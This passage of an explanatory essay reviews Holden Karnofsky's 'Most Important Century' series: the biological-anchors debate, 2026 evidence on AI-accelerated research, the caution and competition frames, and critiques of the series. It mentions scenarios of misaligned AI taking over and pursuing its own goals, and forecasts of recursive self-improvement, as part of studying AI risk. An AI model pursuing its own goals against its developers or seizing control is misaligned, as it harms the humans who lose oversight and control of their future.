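The method could also be too optimistic, because it assumes that computing power is the main obstacle. Someone still has to arrange for an AI to attempt research millions of times and get a useful score for each attempt. Other critics say that trial and error will never produce real understanding, however large the model. Karnofsky answers that "true understanding" may just be very good pattern recognition, and that these critics have been poor at predicting what would be difficult for AI. He adds that the forecast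 could still be right if a breakthrough is needed, since researchers have decades to make one.

Cotra's most demanding version, the evolution anchor, assumes that repeating what natural selection achieved would take as many computations as all animal brains in history performed. Even this version gives about a 50% chance by 2100. Karnofsky considers it very conservative, because machine learning improves a model much faster than natural selection improves a species. But the calculation counts only the animals' brains, and re-running evolution would also require simulating their environment.

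Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose earlier work influenced the series, attacked the whole approach in his 2021 essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. He argued that brains and AI use computation so differently that the amount one needs is a poor guide to the amount the other needs. He pointed out that a brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive in the year computers can draw 20 watts. He also recalled that in 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec had used an estimate of the brain's computing power to predict human-level machines by about 2010. Yudkowsky himself expected AGI sooner than Cotra did.

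Karnofsky replied in a supplement, *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. Developers could probably afford even very wasteful ways of building transformative AI by the end of the century, so he treats the method as a rough limit on how long it is likely to take. The limit is not strict, because enough computing power does not guarantee that anyone will know how to use it. This reading answers Yudkowsky's complaint about precision and allows for earlier arrival. It also leaves much less support for the middle of the forecast, since a loose upper limit can make 2100 look late without making 2060 any more likely than 2040.

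### The forecast in late 2026

In 2022, Cotra moved her median forecast from about 2050 to about 2040. Evidence from 2026 points to a much earlier date. The most detailed study is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic and interviewed about 15 of its employees. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at roughly twice their earlier pace, and faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

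Karnofsky suggested in 2021 that AI short of PASTA might help researchers so much that PASTA would arrive earlier than biological anchors implied. In September, Anthropic published an estimate, based on ratings by its own models, that its model Claude led 26% of the company's research and development in August under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.

METR's estimate is uncertain, though. According to Lorica, it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning.

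The study bears on the full-automation objection. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) But a bottleneck may become visible only when everything around it speeds up. A discussion of a LessWrong post by Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, includes an example. Suppose researchers spend half their time writing code and half on other work, and need both in fixed proportions. If AI makes the coding instant, they can spend all their time on the other work, so their output doubles and then stops rising. A doubling at Anthropic could therefore mean that an explosion is approaching, or it could be a single large gain.

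Forecasters at the AI Futures Project lean towards an explosion. Their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had already moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. After METR's study, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed progress. They mean AI so good at AI research that a company would rather have it alone than the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028.

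Lifland and colleagues quickly made this change because their own model had failed. Less than three months earlier, even its most aggressive version, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up as large as the one they now infer. They could not firmly explain the failure. They support the new dates with several extrapolations, most of which fall between early 2027 and mid-2028. But much of the data comes from Anthropic, including its employees' reports of their own productivity, so the agreement among the extrapolations is weaker evidence than it looks.

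Paul Christiano, another influence on the series, has also changed his mind. He now thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months, according to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October that its own AI progress had not sped up significantly. AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. But in November Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's senior leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. It is hard to know how far Anthropic's experience applies to other companies.

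Even so, Karnofsky's dates now look late. Slow economic growth had made him especially sceptical of forecasts for 2036 or earlier. If the lowest figure from Lifland and colleagues is roughly right, his minimum of 10% by 2036 was much too cautious, and a median of 2060 is very hard to defend. His warning about measurement has held up better. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues also write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure.

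Some parts of PASTA now exist. AI can write most of a laboratory's code and do original research in mathematics. In October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems, mostly from a single prompt each. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of an error. Karnofsky's training plan needs a reliable way to judge results, which mathematics has because software can check a formal proof line by line. There is no comparable way to check a new theory of ageing. Much of METR's evidence, like the mathematics results, concerns tasks with clear answers.

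No one has yet shown an AI system, or a group of them, that can run a whole research programme without people. Even the AI researcher forecast for 2027 would automate only AI research. PASTA would also have to handle biology, materials and manufacturing, where people or machines must run physical experiments and wait for the results. AI that automates its own development might soon learn to do this, but that is a further prediction. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. It agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

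## What Karnofsky asked of readers, and how they responded

In *AI Timelines*, a September 2021 post, Karnofsky explains why so few experts were making his argument. He says nobody was an expert on forecasting transformative AI, because it draws on machine learning, neuroscience, growth economics, history and probability theory, and no job or degree covers them all. He isn't sure the subject would suit a university department, and he compares it to election forecasting, which is a different skill from political science.

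Karnofsky didn't want to leave the question to AI researchers either. He compared relying on them to asking solar or oil companies to forecast climate change.

Karnofsky imagines a sceptic who finds the discussion small, homogeneous and insular, and suspects clever people of telling themselves a flattering story about their place in history. The sceptic asks him to come back when hundreds or thousands of experts have reached a consensus like the one on climate change. Karnofsky accepts the description but would rather run some risk of self-delusion than wait, because a field could take decades to form and transformative AI might arrive first. He also thinks that always insisting on a consensus is a dangerous habit, because people who do so will never be among the first to act on something important.

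He also appeals to Cunningham's Law, the internet adage that the best way to get a right answer is to post a wrong one. He argues that the people with the best objections may have thought the idea too silly to discuss, and that if so, making it better known and more influential would draw them out.

Open Philanthropy got outside reviews of several of the reports behind the series. Machine learning researchers reviewed the biological anchors report, economists reviewed Davidson's report on explosive growth, and academics who work on uncertainty reviewed the report on semi-informative priors. For a report on the brain's computing power, Open Philanthropy published notes from more than 20 conversations with experts. Roodman's curve of world output had no separate review, though Davidson's report used much of it. Some reviewers disagreed strongly with the reports, but Karnofsky says none of them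 showed that a report contradicted a clear consensus.

Those reviews could catch mistakes within a subject. An economist could judge whether growth models predict explosive growth once machines replace workers, but had no special knowledge of whether such machines would exist by 2060. Favorable reviews of separate reports also don't establish the conclusion Karnofsky drew from all of them together, and there was no report on lock-in to review.

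Karnofsky's case against waiting is a convincing reason to investigate the hypothesis but a less convincing reason to promote it, because people who accept an idea are seldom the ones who look hardest for its flaws.

### Caution and competition

In the Cold Takes post *How to make the best of the most important century?*, Karnofsky discusses what people should do. He describes two "frames", or ways of looking at the problem, that often lead to opposite actions.

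The "caution" frame is about how the transition happens. Karnofsky ranks four outcomes from worst to best:

1. Misaligned AI takes over and pursues its own goals.
2. Rival groups with advanced technology race to copy themselves and expand through space. They might go to war, or one ruler might gain permanent control of much of the galaxy.
3. Countries negotiate in advance, perhaps by limiting how many digital people each may create and where they may live.
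4. The world delays every irreversible step while people work out together what future they want. The philosopher Toby Ord calls this the "Long Reflection".

The order isn't strict, since the second outcome could be worse than the first if power went to people who wanted to cause suffering. Someone who accepts the ranking will want to slow things down. They might discourage heavy investment in AI, or set up talks between the great powers modelled on the Pugwash conferences, which aim to reduce the risk of war.

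The "competition" frame is about who develops PASTA first. That government or company could make many of the decisions that follow, so it would matter whether an authoritarian government developed it first. People who think this way might push for more AI investment in freer countries, or try to speed up companies whose leaders they trust.

Karnofsky takes both frames seriously but fears that people will overrate competition. Helping good people beat bad ones is more exciting than preventing an accident that would hurt everyone, and people are too sure which side is good. Speeding up a favoured company can also be lucrative. The frames can overlap, since a cautious person might want one country to hurry now to gain a large enough lead to slow down later.

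Much of the choice depends on how hard it is to make AI pursue the goals its developers intend. If it is very hard, a race could be disastrous whoever wins, but if it is easy, who wins matters more. Karnofsky cites an informal survey sent to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk. Respondents' estimates of the chance that AI not pursuing its developers' intended goals would drastically worsen the future ranged from below 5% to above 95%, with answers spread throughout that range.

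He thinks some actions would help under either frame. People could research how to control AI and answer open strategic questions, make governments more humane and thoughtful, and build a community of people who take the risks seriously, especially inside AI companies and governments. He is less hopeful about donations, and writes that even $1 trillion sent to the right place would not solve the problem.

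Even these actions can have mixed effects. One of his examples of safety research is training AI on human feedback so that it reflects preferences that are hard to define. The same technique later helped turn chatbots into popular products, which brought more money and competition into AI, a serious drawback from the caution frame.

In *Call to Vigilance*, which closes the series, Karnofsky described his mood as a mix of "intensity, urgency, confusion and hesitance". He asked readers to learn about AI and policy, meet others who were interested, and move their careers closer to the problem when they could, rather than rush to "do something" and then move on. He also linked to a form where people could list their skills and interests, in case he or his grantees needed them later. In 2024, he added a note sending readers to a newer census run by 80,000 Hours.

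### Interviewers' objections

In *Holden Karnofsky on the most important century*, the 80,000 Hours interviewer asked why people shouldn't just focus on the real world. Karnofsky replied that he had begun with malaria nets and kept looking for ways to help more people. That search led him to animals, then to future people, some of whom might be digital. He compared where he ended up to avant-garde jazz, which can sound like noise to someone who has just discovered Louis Armstrong.

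The series reached a much larger audience in October 2021, when the journalist Ezra Klein interviewed Karnofsky on a New York Times podcast. Klein admired his willingness to explore strange ideas but said of the wilder predictions, "I have a lot of trouble believing it". In The New York Times' *Transcript* (2021), Klein presses him on physical limits, noting that drugs need slow trials on people, houses need wood, and growth has already damaged the climate. Karnofsky answers that AI could produce many candidate drugs at once, even if each still had to wait years for a trial. He adds that if a fast-growing population of AIs spread through space and humans could use none of its wealth, this would be terrible for people but still enormously important.

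In *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*, a January 2023 episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel asks whether someone who foresaw the Industrial Revolution could have made it go better. Karnofsky offers the Enlightenment thinkers as a possible example, since their ideas about rights took hold in Britain before it became so powerful. Patel points out that they weren't anticipating an industrial revolution, and that people who did think about one might have ended up with the politics of Karl Marx. Karnofsky replies, without claiming much confidence, that people should try, and that research on making AI behave as intended would be worthwhile at any time.

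The example supports Patel's argument more than Karnofsky's. The Enlightenment thinkers did good without a forecast, which is a reason to do generally useful work. But it doesn't show that people who see a transition coming can steer it, and Karnofsky needs some version of that claim to argue that living in the most important century gives anyone special influence.

Patel also asked why living in a strange century should make transformative AI more likely. Karnofsky replied that he uses the strangeness only to answer people who reject the AI forecast as too wild. He then proposed a higher starting probability that this century is the most important than he had in 2021. If growth can continue for only about 80 more centuries, this century is already one of the 80 most significant, so the probability starts above 1%. Raising it to 15–30% takes a Bayes factor of about 14 to 34, compared with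 the hundreds he needed before. But this calculation assumes that the most important century must fall in the period of fast growth. He also agreed with Patel that growth alone makes this century look less special than the last one or two.

There is better evidence that the series became a standard introduction to its subject than that it changed what anyone did. In *This could be the most important century*, 80,000 Hours recommends all the main posts, along with MacAskill's reasons for doubt. One critic reports that new research scholars at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute discussed drafts as part of their induction, and that people later recommended the posts to anyone curious about AI safety. Interviews and praise don't establish that anyone acted differently, and the series explained a commitment Open Philanthropy had already made. As Klein noted, Open Philanthropy wrote in 2018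 that it would probably recommend at least half its available money for causes concerned with the far future.

### Is "most important" too vague to test?

That critic later wrote the fullest critique of the series, on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2023. He objects that Karnofsky never says what would make one century more important than another, so nobody can check whether this one qualifies. In his view, Karnofsky mixes the definition with the evidence, like someone who calls 4 the most important number because it equals 2 + 2. Readers can then agree that this "could" be the most important century while meaning different things by it. The critic also distrusts the constant talk of wildness. He thinks it prepares readers to excuse weak arguments, and that vivid details about digital people and galactic settlement make the story feel more likely even though each added detail makes it less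 likely.

Karnofsky comes closest to defining his phrase in the Cold Takes post *Some additional detail on what I mean by "most important century"*. He gives it two senses, one for each part of his thesis. In the first, the most important century is the one that gives humans their best opportunity to influence what comes after them, while the second sense depends on lock-in.

The first sense allows comparisons between centuries, but Karnofsky makes few. A forum commenter suggested that the world wars or the Cold War might have mattered more, because they helped decide who would develop AI. Karnofsky answered that the effects of actions so long before the transition were chaotic and unpredictable. In the same Cold Takes post, he imagines a digital person in 2080 who believes they live in the most important decade, and later digital people who say the same of their day. He writes that "they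 could all be right". If so, importance depends on who is judging and how long a day feels to them, and the critic's complaint about the title is fair.

The complaint has less force against the forecasts. Events can make "more than a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036" look better or worse, whatever "most important" means. The title may also matter little in practice. The commenter who mentioned the Cold War pointed out that several later revolutions as large as AI would greatly reduce the chance that this century is the most important, but would hardly change what people should do now. Someone commenting on another forum post, *The most important century the animation*, asked what would follow if this were only the 17th most important century. Karnofsky kept the title because he thought "extraordinarily important century" would undersell his claim. He told Patel he wanted readers to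 know that he was saying something crazy and should have to defend it.

The critic's other main argument comes from the economist Philip Trammell. Suppose an argument has ten steps and nine out of ten readers accept each one. If their doubts are independent, only about 35% will accept all ten. Those who do will notice that nearly everyone rejects any particular objection, and they may decide that the sceptics are confused, even though about 65% of readers are sceptics. Trammell concludes that widespread disbelief is evidence against an argument, even when no single sceptic has a persuasive objection.

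This conflicts with Karnofsky's hope that publicity would bring out the best objections. The critic says that people who find writing vague often don't criticise it, because they would first have to clarify it themselves. Supporters can then take the silence as a good sign. Silence meant little in 2021, when few people had heard of the hypothesis, but it became harder to dismiss as the series spread.

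Several commenters defended Karnofsky. One said the critic had misused the phrase "as much rigor as possible", which Karnofsky had applied to his general approach to strange ideas, not to the posts. Another thought it unfair to judge accessible blog posts as if they were philosophy papers. Someone else replied that anyone asking readers to change their views so much should set out the argument clearly, rather than leave critics to do it. Karnofsky is unlikely to adopt the standards of academic philosophy, which he described in a 2025 interview as "an extremely unimpressive field" with poor methods.

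### From Cold Takes to Anthropic

In early 2023, Karnofsky followed the series with practical posts on Cold Takes about spreading helpful messages, choosing a job and what AI companies could do. He left Open Philanthropy's leadership, became a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a foreign-policy think tank, and then joined Anthropic. He has worked there on the Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards the company plans to use as its models become more capable.

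In August 2025, Karnofsky returned to the thesis on the Clearer Thinking podcast. According to the episode summary, *The most important century (with Holden Karnofsky)* (2025), he stood by his argument about the limits of growth. He now described the critical threshold as the point when AI can do the work of the best human AI research teams. He guessed that it might then take 6 to 12 months to reach superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability.

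He also discussed "success without dignity", in which people respond badly to the danger and things go well anyway. This could happen if AI turns out to have fairly human values, or if safety research advances quickly in the short period after AI reaches human level. He compared AI training with evolution, which selected humans for having many children and produced people who often want other things. But he called natural selection "a bit of a worst case" for how someone would train an AI.

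His job at Anthropic is in tension with the caution frame. The company builds some of the most capable AI in the world, and in 2021 Karnofsky had listed speeding up well-run AI companies as an action that people in the competition frame might favour. He had also warned that such work was attractive for bad reasons. He has a personal stake too, which he has disclosed, through his marriage to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. Her brother Dario is its chief executive and one of the people Karnofsky thanked in the series. Karnofsky's remark about oil companies and the climate now applies to his own forecasts.

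But he had also urged people who took the caution frame seriously to work inside AI companies, and his own work at one, Anthropic, is on safeguards. In the summary of *The most important century (with Holden Karnofsky)*, he describes Anthropic's aims as securing its systems and reducing the risks of AI takeover and of extreme human abuse of AI. Whether this justifies helping a leading company depends on what the company does when caution would set it back. A reader of one of his later posts asked whether a company that builds more powerful AI to stay ahead of its rivals, intending to switch to safety research in time, would recognise when to "hit the pause button".
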